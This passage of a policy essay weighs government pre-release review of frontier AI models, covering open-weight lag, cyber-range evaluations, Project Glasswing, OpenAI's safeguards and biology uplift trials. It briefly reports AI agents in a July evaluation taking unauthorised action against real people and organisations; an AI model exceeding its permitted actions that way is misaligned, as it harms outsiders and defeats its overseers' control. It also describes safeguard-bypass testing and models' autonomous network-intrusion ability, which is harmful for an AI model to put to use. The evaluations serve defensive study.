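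Kapoor and colleagues would put the effort into resilience instead, which means strengthening the things an attacker might hit. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and say it must become central. This could mean faster software repairs, backups that an intruder cannot reach, or better early detection of disease outbreaks. Such measures work whichever model an attacker uses, including a foreign or stolen one, and do not require anyone to decide who may release what.

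The main difficulty with resilience is time, because a hospital may need years to replace old equipment and a new model can arrive within months. People also have to know what to prepare for, and early testing is one of the better ways to find out. Testing therefore complements resilience, though blocking releases competes with it for money and attention. Kapoor and colleagues grant that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

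### What the state can add

According to OpenAI's proposal, the federal government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate". The proposal lists classified intelligence, expertise in cyber defence and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, secure computing, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. An AI company may find that its model can attack a certain type of industrial controller, but not know that a hostile state has been looking for a way to do this. The company also can't order a power company to install a fix.

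Khan agrees these assets are real but doubts they are ready for use. Applying them to AI models would take security clearances, data-sharing arrangements and interagency cooperation that do not yet exist in usable form. The government also lacks model access, the latest testing methods and the developers' own specialists. The objection is serious because the premise may be true of the US government as a whole but not of the small office that would do the work.

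Independent auditors could supply some of what is missing. OpenAI proposes that large developers hire one every year. Khan notes that such an audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Amodei would let either a government agency or private organisations test the models. Under the private option, which he calls a "regulatory markets" approach, the government would authorise and inspect the testers. Private testers can pay higher salaries and hire faster than a government agency, but if the developer chooses and pays its tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient. Khan suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from nothing.

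A good auditor can make up for a developer's lack of testing skill, but only the state can provide secret intelligence or the authority to make others act. This premise is therefore strongest for attacks on critical infrastructure and for weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

### Whether involvement does more good than harm

The last premise is the hardest to establish. Amodei himself raises an objection he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He would confine the blocking power to four risks (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three) and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

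Two days after he published this, the Commerce Department used such a power without those protections. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that the order followed no standard and was based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. The government reportedly had no plans to treat other models with comparable cyber abilities the same way.

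Supporters of review can answer that this happens when a government has no proper procedure and uses whatever law is available. Rozenshtein draws a similar conclusion and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. That is a good argument for replacing improvised power with legal power, but it doesn't show that officials would use the legal power well.

Other critics fear that licensing would protect the leading companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would draw accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance, and it did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the proposal to drug companies designing a generic-drug approval process so costly that no generic reaches the market.

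A self-interested proposal may still be a good one, so Amodei's motives matter less here than the rule's effects, which could be considerable. A new company cannot spread the cost of testing over millions of customers as a large one can. An open-weight developer is even worse off, because it cannot promise to withdraw a model that later proves dangerous. OpenAI writes that a framework should not lock today's industry structure into law. Khan replies that nothing in the proposal ensures this, and likens the audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up meets as it reaches the frontier. Whether the requirements keep start-ups out depends on where the threshold is set and who pays for the audits and tests.

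### A worked example, with invented numbers

A simple calculation helps to show what the last premise requires. A review pays for itself when

p × H × r > c × d

Here p is the chance of a severe event, H is the cost of that event, and r is the share of the risk that the review removes. The delay lasts d days, and c is the cost of each day.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a severe event in its first year, the event would cost $10 billion, and a review delays the release by 30 days at a cost of $1 million a day. These figures are invented. The expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, and the delay costs $30 million. If the review removes 40% of the risk, it reduces the expected loss by $40 million, for a net gain of $10 million. If it removes only 10%, it reduces the expected loss by $10 million, for a net loss of $20 million. The review breaks even if it removes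 30% of the risk.

The result therefore depends on r, which is the product of three things: the chance that the testers find the problem, the share of the risk that the resulting change removes, and the share that would not arise anyway from another source. If the testers have an 80% chance of finding the problem, the change removes half the risk, and there is no other source, r is 80% × 50% × 100%, or 40%. Waiting alone removes almost none of the risk if the developer releases the model unchanged on day 31.

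These factors differ between domains:

- *Cyber.* Testers can watch a model break into a system, and a delay lets defenders repair flaws first. But other models with the same ability may arrive soon.
- *Biological.* A test says less about what a novice could achieve in a laboratory, and thirty days is too short to produce a vaccine. Most of r has to come from better safeguards or narrower access.
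- *Chemical.* An attacker still has to obtain and handle the ingredients. Existing controls on them already remove some of the risk, which leaves less for a review to remove.
- *Autonomous execution.* A model may cause harm while the company is still using it internally, and a review at the point of release comes too late for that.

The harm from delay also varies. Holding back an entire model because of its biology answers keeps it from people who want it for accounting. Releasing the model with those answers blocked does much less harm.

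#### Why averages mislead

The expected loss of $100 million is an average of a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage and a 99% chance of none, so a $30 million review will usually look like a waste. Experience is also a poor guide to p. If p is 1%, twenty releases in a row will pass without a severe event about 82% of the time, and if it is 0.1%, about 98% of the time. Twenty such releases are therefore weak evidence for either value. Yet at 0.1% the expected loss is only $10 million, so even a review that prevented all of it would not be worth $30 million.

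Averaging H loses just as much information. Suppose nine severe events in ten cost $1 billion and the tenth costs $91 billion, for an average of $10 billion. A review that prevents 40% of the smaller events and none of the largest would stop more than a third of all severe events but remove less than 4% of the expected loss. A review that prevents only half of the largest events would stop one severe event in twenty but remove over 45% of the loss. The first review would look far better if judged by the number of incidents prevented.

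People also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they insure a house. This favours review for the worst risks. But this reasoning can go too far, because a large enough H will justify any delay, however small p is. Anyone who proposes a very large H should have to describe how the event would happen.

The formula also leaves out costs that do not grow by the day, such as a competitor that never enters the market or a decision made to punish a political opponent. In the favourable case above, the review's net benefit is only $10 million, so fixed costs above that amount would reverse the result.

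### If somebody else will release it anyway

The most important question is how much of the risk other developers would create anyway, because a large share could undermine the whole argument. A government can review only the companies within its reach. If a foreign developer then publishes a model with the same ability, attackers will use that one, and the review will have only delayed the harm.

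If the 1% risk in the invented example is spread evenly over the year, and an equally able open-weight model appears after three months, the review can affect only a quarter of the year's risk. That cuts r from 40% to 10% and turns the review's $10 million gain into a $20 million loss. With these figures, the review breaks even only if the rival model takes at least nine months to appear.

#### How far behind open-weight models are

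Several groups have measured the real lag, and their answers depend on the ability they looked at.

- *General ability.* Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day on which each model's weights became public and looked back to the first publicly available closed model with the same score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the closed model it matched was 93 days old.
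- *Length of tasks.* Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, based on how long a task the models can complete.
- *Cyber ability.* AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found a similar gap with a different leading model, GLM-5.3.

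The cyber figures are the relevant ones for a decision about cyber risk. They are roughly two to three times Raschka's 64 days, but still shorter than the nine months in the example. The nine months come from invented numbers, so this comparison doesn't settle whether real reviews are worth their cost. If the severe event cost $100 billion instead of $10 billion, a lag of about four weeks would be enough.

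All these measurements count from the date a closed model becomes available to the public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a government that sees models before release could have somewhat more warning than these figures imply.

American law can do little about the shortest of these lags. The best American open-weight model in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi. If the US government had banned every American open-weight release, the best downloadable model in the world would still have been Kimi. According to Mozilla, the government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

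#### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Foreign developers can also choose to hold something back. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training, and found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during that training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot says nobody set out to teach the model hacking. The company attributes the skill to security material in the model's general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

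Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose, with the usual protections on.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

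| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and removed only about a sixth of the model's gains since K3. The skill evidently comes largely from being good at code, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. Anyone who downloads the weights can also try to train the missing material back in.

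Moonshot defended the release on grounds of marginal risk, saying that it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of cyber ability and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a clear principle, and more than most developers have offered. But the baseline is doubtful, because an attacker does not have free use of a closed model. A better comparison is with other models that anyone can download. K3.1 Pro also meets that standard on Moonshot's own test, where it scored below DeepSeek's model, though the version without the cuts would have scored above it.

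British tests were less reassuring. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). The US government had forced Mythos 5 and one other model offline in June, and five months later anyone could download a model that did about as well on those tests.

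#### What remains of the case for review

A few months can still help, because defenders can repair the flaws that a new model finds in that time, and those repairs also protect against the later open-weight model. Some of the benefit in the formula then lasts beyond the lag, so r falls less than in the simple calculation.

The lag may also depend partly on American releases. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of Anthropic's Fable model, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs, according to Forkast. If the accusation is right, withholding an American model from the public for a month could delay its imitators too, and catching the accounts that collect its outputs might delay them longer. If Moonshot could have reached the same level without distillation, a 30-day review would use up nearly half of the 64-day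 American lead.

More generally, every developer can excuse a release by saying that others will do the same, and each may be right about its own model while the ability available to attackers keeps rising. K3.1 Pro added little compared with DeepSeek's model but a great deal compared with K3, which Moonshot had released only months before. One country's review cannot solve this problem. Solving it would take an agreement between the governments of countries with frontier developers, or at least similar rules on when a developer may publish weights.

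Until then, the case for national review is weakest for a hosted model that only matches what people can already download, and strongest for a model that would put a dangerous ability into open weights for the first time. AISI's evidence suggests K3.1 Pro was a model of the second kind, and neither the UK nor the US government had the power to review it before Moonshot published the weights.

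## Cyber capabilities

Delaying a release is useful only if someone uses the time, and in computer security, defenders can use it to fix flaws before anyone attacks them. This is one reason the US government first intervened in release decisions because of cyber capabilities. The 2023 voluntary commitments listed biological weapons first, but the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409, the approval of partner lists and the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline all concerned the ability to break into computers.

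### Why cyber came first

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. Attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities in much the same way, but defenders repair the ones they find and attackers use them. Both especially want to find zero-days, which are vulnerabilities the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model that can find zero-days for a bank's security team can also find them for a thief.

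Attacks are also easy to copy. Millions of machines run the same software, so an exploit that works on one will usually work on every other unpatched machine. The first attack may take months of skilled work, but the next thousand take very little work and, unlike poisonings, need no new materials.

A model that is good at hacking is both a threat and a tool to governments, so they have two reasons to want it early. They must protect their own networks, and their intelligence agencies break into other countries' networks. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Governments have no comparable dual interest in biological weapons, which a treaty bans.

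### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare. The software developer Simon Willison agreed in a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026).

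Project Glasswing gave the model to defenders first. Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in usage credits. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

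AISI tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack without human help. The range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and was also the first model to complete a range that imitates an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

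Anthropic reported in its first update on the project that one release from a partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and that another partner, Oracle, was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

The restricted period lasted nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released two related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more widely. According to mythos.one, an unofficial website, Fable 5 passes high-risk questions to an older model, while Mythos 5 drops some safeguards for trusted partners. Glasswing later became part of a programme with three access tiers that security teams can apply to.

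### The head-start argument

The reasoning behind Glasswing has five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. *Restricted access.* The developer gives the model only to defenders. This works as long as nobody steals the weights and no rival publishes an equally able model.
2. *Discovery.* Defenders use the model to look for flaws. They have to find the ones that attackers would find later.
3. *Repair.* Someone checks each finding, and the people who maintain the software write a patch, which is a small change that removes the flaw.
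4. *Installation.* Everyone who runs the software installs the patch. Until they do, they remain exposed, and publishing the patch may show attackers where the flaw was.
5. *Wider release.* The developer opens the model to others. An attacker who points it at the same software now finds fewer usable flaws, so the release adds less risk than it would have done before.

The need to install patches is easy to overlook. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a self-spreading program called WannaCry used that flaw to disrupt hospitals across England, because many of their computers still lacked the patch. After AISI's latest tests the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital can't always patch that quickly, since someone must first check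 that the patch won't stop a scanner working.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target, but a defender who lets an agent change live systems may cause the outage he is trying to prevent.

#### When repairs fall behind

Suppose, with invented numbers, that partners find 1,000 real flaws a month, maintainers can repair 200 a month, and users take two months to install each patch. After four months, partners have found 4,000 flaws and maintainers have repaired 800, but users have installed only the 400 patches from the first two months, which protect them against 10% of the known flaws. After eight months that share is 15%, but the number of known flaws without a patch has doubled from 3,200 to 6,400. Adding people to check findings and write patches would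 help a great deal in this example, while more time barely helps.

Repairing most of a network's flaws can also leave it open to attack. If a network has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and each has an independent 90% chance of being repaired, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 10%. Real attacks often need several flaws in a row, so repairing one of them can stop the attack, but a large count of repaired flaws is still weak evidence that a network is safe.

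The restricted period also produces a list of flaws that nobody has fixed, which is itself worth stealing.

### What the repair figures show

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, quoted the ledger's figures for 22 May. The security firm VulnCheck made a later count, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

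| Date | Reported to maintainers | Marked as fixed | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% |
| November 2026 | 5,083 (217 fixed and 4,866 others) | 217 | 4.3% |

The number of reported flaws more than tripled, while the share fixed fell. In the same month, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in some British tests. Defenders of open-source software had therefore largely lost their head start, with more than 95% of the reported flaws not marked as fixed.

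The first backlog forms before flaws are reported to maintainers. An undated later version of Anthropic's ledger lists 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or about 17%, and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic says this human review limits the pace. It has sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers and warns that some may be false alarms.

Some of the reported vulnerabilities were false alarms. Five months into the project, VulnCheck found 202 fixed findings across 113 projects. Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates more entries than were marked fixed. VulnCheck therefore questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% of its findings were real. It cited curl, a widely used data transfer program, whose lead developer had received five reports. One was a real vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were wrong. Anthropic lowered several totals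 in November after finding that many reports duplicated one another.

If many of the reports are wrong, fewer dangerous flaws remain than the table suggests. But someone still has to read each report before dismissing it. In June, open-source maintainers and companies' security teams were telling VulnCheck that the number of reports was overwhelming them.

The ledger also leaves out the flaws that large partners fix in their own products, where progress looks much better. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand that month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). The head start has worked best for organisations that can assign hundreds of engineers to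 fixing flaws. It has worked much less well for small projects maintained by a few volunteers, which large companies also build on.

#### Are attackers using the new flaws?

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

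This low share is somewhat reassuring, since most flaws never hurt anyone. But when the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026.

In September and early November, British officials had seen no increase in attacks to match the surge in newly found flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about. The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones.

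So attackers mostly benefited from failures at the fourth step, installation, and from ordinary carelessness. Holding back the newest model does little to prevent either. But the NCSC's mention of resold access gives developers a reason to check who their customers are, since a reseller can pass access to people the developer hasn't vetted.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and the release of GPT-6 Astra

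OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under a document called the Preparedness Framework. Its top cyber rating is "Critical", and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from beginning to end against well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

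Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had received a rating of "High", which is below "Critical". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" for its next model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in web browser software that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. Security experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it turned new flaws in each into working attacks.

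An outside test by the security company Irregular gave a more cautious result. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular judged that attackers could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk, but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Both of OpenAI's conditions concern well-protected systems, so the rating depends partly on what counts as hardened.

#### What users received

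OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, drawing partly on lessons from its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky and added monitoring that can stop a task midway. In tests with prompts designed to get past its protections, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can try more than once, so preventing misuse also depends heavily on whether OpenAI notices the attempts and closes the account.

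OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, starting with a limited set of organisations. It promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT subscribers and software developers would get the model over the following days. A small group of testers got access to its advanced cyber abilities, and more defenders were to get access later through Daybreak.

Figures for the previous generation show how much the access tiers matter. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gave the share of advanced security requests that each version answered:

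| Version | Share answered |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for ordinary users | 1.5% |
| The same model through Daybreak Blue, without the outer layer of cyber filters | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the outer filters made almost no difference, presumably because OpenAI had trained the model itself to refuse. Defenders needed the specialised version for this kind of work. A single decision by officials to approve or block "GPT-5.6" would therefore have been too crude, because customers with different permissions were in effect using different products.

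### AISI's tests of the two Astra models

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy. AISI had deliberately left a weak route into The Last Ones for models to find, but it left none in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compared three OpenAI models. AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch and tested it from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

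The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that looks for malicious programs. The models started without login details, and AISI gave them no guidance beyond their task, which was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows computers.

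| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the condition about new end-to-end attacks.

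#### How far the result reaches

Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. It is even less certain that the result carries over to other networks, because repeated runs on one network provide little evidence of that.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary subscriber would have a much harder time getting the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for broader cyber access.

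The network also had no security team watching it. A team with 15 hours to notice an intruder might have stopped the attack, though many organisations have nobody on watch overnight. Irregular's tests suggest that the lack of a security team matters, because evading detection was the skill in which GPT-6 Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% against 51%.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, so the test is better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to get into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

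Other limits of the simulation could make the models look more or less capable than they are. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent patches. The network was small and had no cloud services, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. It also had no real users to make mistakes and no forgotten old equipment. AISI calls the result a floor for the models' abilities, since more time, better tools or a human partner could improve on it. AISI did not measure uplift, which matters most for a decision about misuse.

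The models had no internet access during these runs. Testing with internet access can cause harm. In an earlier evaluation, in July, AISI ran one security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the problem within about an hour. A government that reviews more models will run more tests of this sort and will need laboratories secure enough to contain them.

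### Is a level of ability enough reason to withhold a model?

An ability threshold is attractive in practice because testers can measure cyber ability fairly directly, while nobody can guarantee that safeguards will hold. Someone worried enough about safeguards failing may reasonably want to withhold a model like GPT-6.2 Astra from the public, whatever protections OpenAI adds.

A fixed threshold goes out of date within months. In April, a model completed The Last Ones for the first time. If the US government had banned the release of any model above that level, by November it would have been withholding hosted American models while anyone could download a comparable Chinese one. The AI Security Institute had warned that its earlier measurement of how far open models lagged did not predict whether they would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance soon suggested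 that they would.

Withholding a model also denies it to defenders who are unlikely to be on a partner list, such as a regional hospital or a volunteer who maintains a small program.

OpenAI calls for stronger safeguards at its Critical level, both during development and before release. The three months after Astra's launch give this approach some support. AI-assisted attacks began to rise in the month Astra launched, but the NCSC attributes the rise to known weaknesses and cheap models. However, three months is a short time, and a careful intruder can go unnoticed for longer.

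A high rating is therefore a good reason to examine a release, but not enough on its own to forbid it. Officials who want a delay should be able to say which repairs defenders will finish in that time and who will make them. If defenders won't finish any, officials should ask for tighter access or better safeguards instead. The case for withholding a model is strongest when the model can find many flaws that available models can't, maintainers are close to repairing those flaws, and the developer can't reliably keep attackers from using the model.

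### When the state would rather keep a flaw secret

An agency that discovers a software flaw can tell the maker, which protects everyone who installs the patch, including the agency's foreign targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy, which leaves its own citizens exposed too. The US National Security Agency reportedly used the flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its attack tool.

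Early access to frontier models could make such choices far more common. Officials who test a model with reduced safeguards could also use it on software that a foreign ministry runs. Nobody has shown publicly that an agency has done this with a model it received for testing. But outsiders would struggle to tell, because a request for a month's delay looks the same whether officials want the time for repairs or for spying. In the White House's reported September request about British testers, the US sought a head start over an ally, though apparently for defensive purposes.

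If many people have AI models that can find a secret flaw, it will not stay secret for long. This weakens the case for keeping it secret and gives an agency a reason to use it quickly, before somebody else finds and reports it.

Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, officials from several departments weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Officials can weigh flaws one at a time when there are few, but Anthropic's ledger alone lists thousands. A workable rule for flaws found while testing a company's model would make disclosure automatic after a fixed number of days, unless a senior official signs an exception.

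Outsiders would also need a way to check that officials follow the rule, and Anthropic's ledger offers a model. For each unrepaired flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description that does not reveal the flaw. Once the description becomes public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash. If government testers did the same, an inspector could see how long they had kept each flaw on the list, but not whether they had left some off.

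Separating the testers from the intelligence agencies would also help. AISI belongs to Britain's science department, although it draws on the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. CAISI's place in the Commerce Department gave it a similar distance from the intelligence agencies until its officials began to report to the White House. Complete separation would deprive the testers of expertise, because the agencies with the strongest motive to keep flaws secret also employ many of the people who understand them best.

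## Biological and chemical capabilities

Most evidence about models' biological and chemical capabilities is indirect, unlike in cyber, where testers can watch a model break into a computer. Nobody can responsibly watch a novice try to build a biological weapon to see how much a model helps, so the evidence comes mostly from written tests, experts who grade plans, and a few experiments in which people do harmless laboratory work that resembles part of a dangerous project. This weaker evidence doesn't necessarily justify a smaller government role than in cyber, because the worst harm could be much greater and governments know things about these weapons that companies don't.

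### Why officials group the two, and how they differ

Official lists and company policies usually group biological and chemical weapons together. Treaties ban both, and both draw on sciences with many peaceful uses. The two categories also overlap, because both treaties cover toxins, which are poisons made by living things.

The differences between biological and chemical weapons matter more for a release decision than their similarities. Unlike a chemical agent, a contagious pathogen reproduces, so an attacker would need very little of it, and the harm could keep growing as it spread to other countries. Vaccines take a long time to develop even when everything goes well. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December.

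A chemical agent harms only the people exposed to it, so an attacker who wants many victims needs a large quantity. That requires buying, storing and moving precursors, the ingredients used to make the agent. Sellers, customs officers or the police may notice the purchases. A chemical attack by a small group would therefore probably be a local disaster, whereas the worst biological outcome is a pandemic.

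Biological and chemical weapons both require materials, equipment and practical skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and its own production buildings, and it tried both kinds of weapon. Its biological attacks failed. Its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but this was far less harm than the group's resources might suggest.

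A model's answer contributes to only part of a project. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and each has a 50% chance of success. The project succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that raises one step to 90% increases the project's chance of success to just under 6%, and a model that raises all five steps to 70% increases it to about 17%. But if the laboratory work has only a 5% chance of success, the project's chance stays near 3% even when the other four steps are at 90%.

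A model may add a lot of risk by helping modestly with every step of developing a biological or chemical weapon, even if excellent help with only one step might add little. This also favours physical controls, because blocking one step lowers the overall risk however good the model is, unless the model can suggest a way around the block.

### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on laboratory uplift. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and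 OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

The work imitated how researchers build a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The five tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing the virus, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

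The main outcome was completion of the three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues called the core sequence.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core sequence, as assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, as experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
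| Cell growing, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Nearly everyone failed the core sequence, with or without AI. The experts had underestimated how hard the work is for beginners and had expected AI to more than double the success rate.

#### What the trial could and could not detect

A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power but had much less because there were so few successes. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, and if AI had tripled the odds, a 73% chance. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the doubling.

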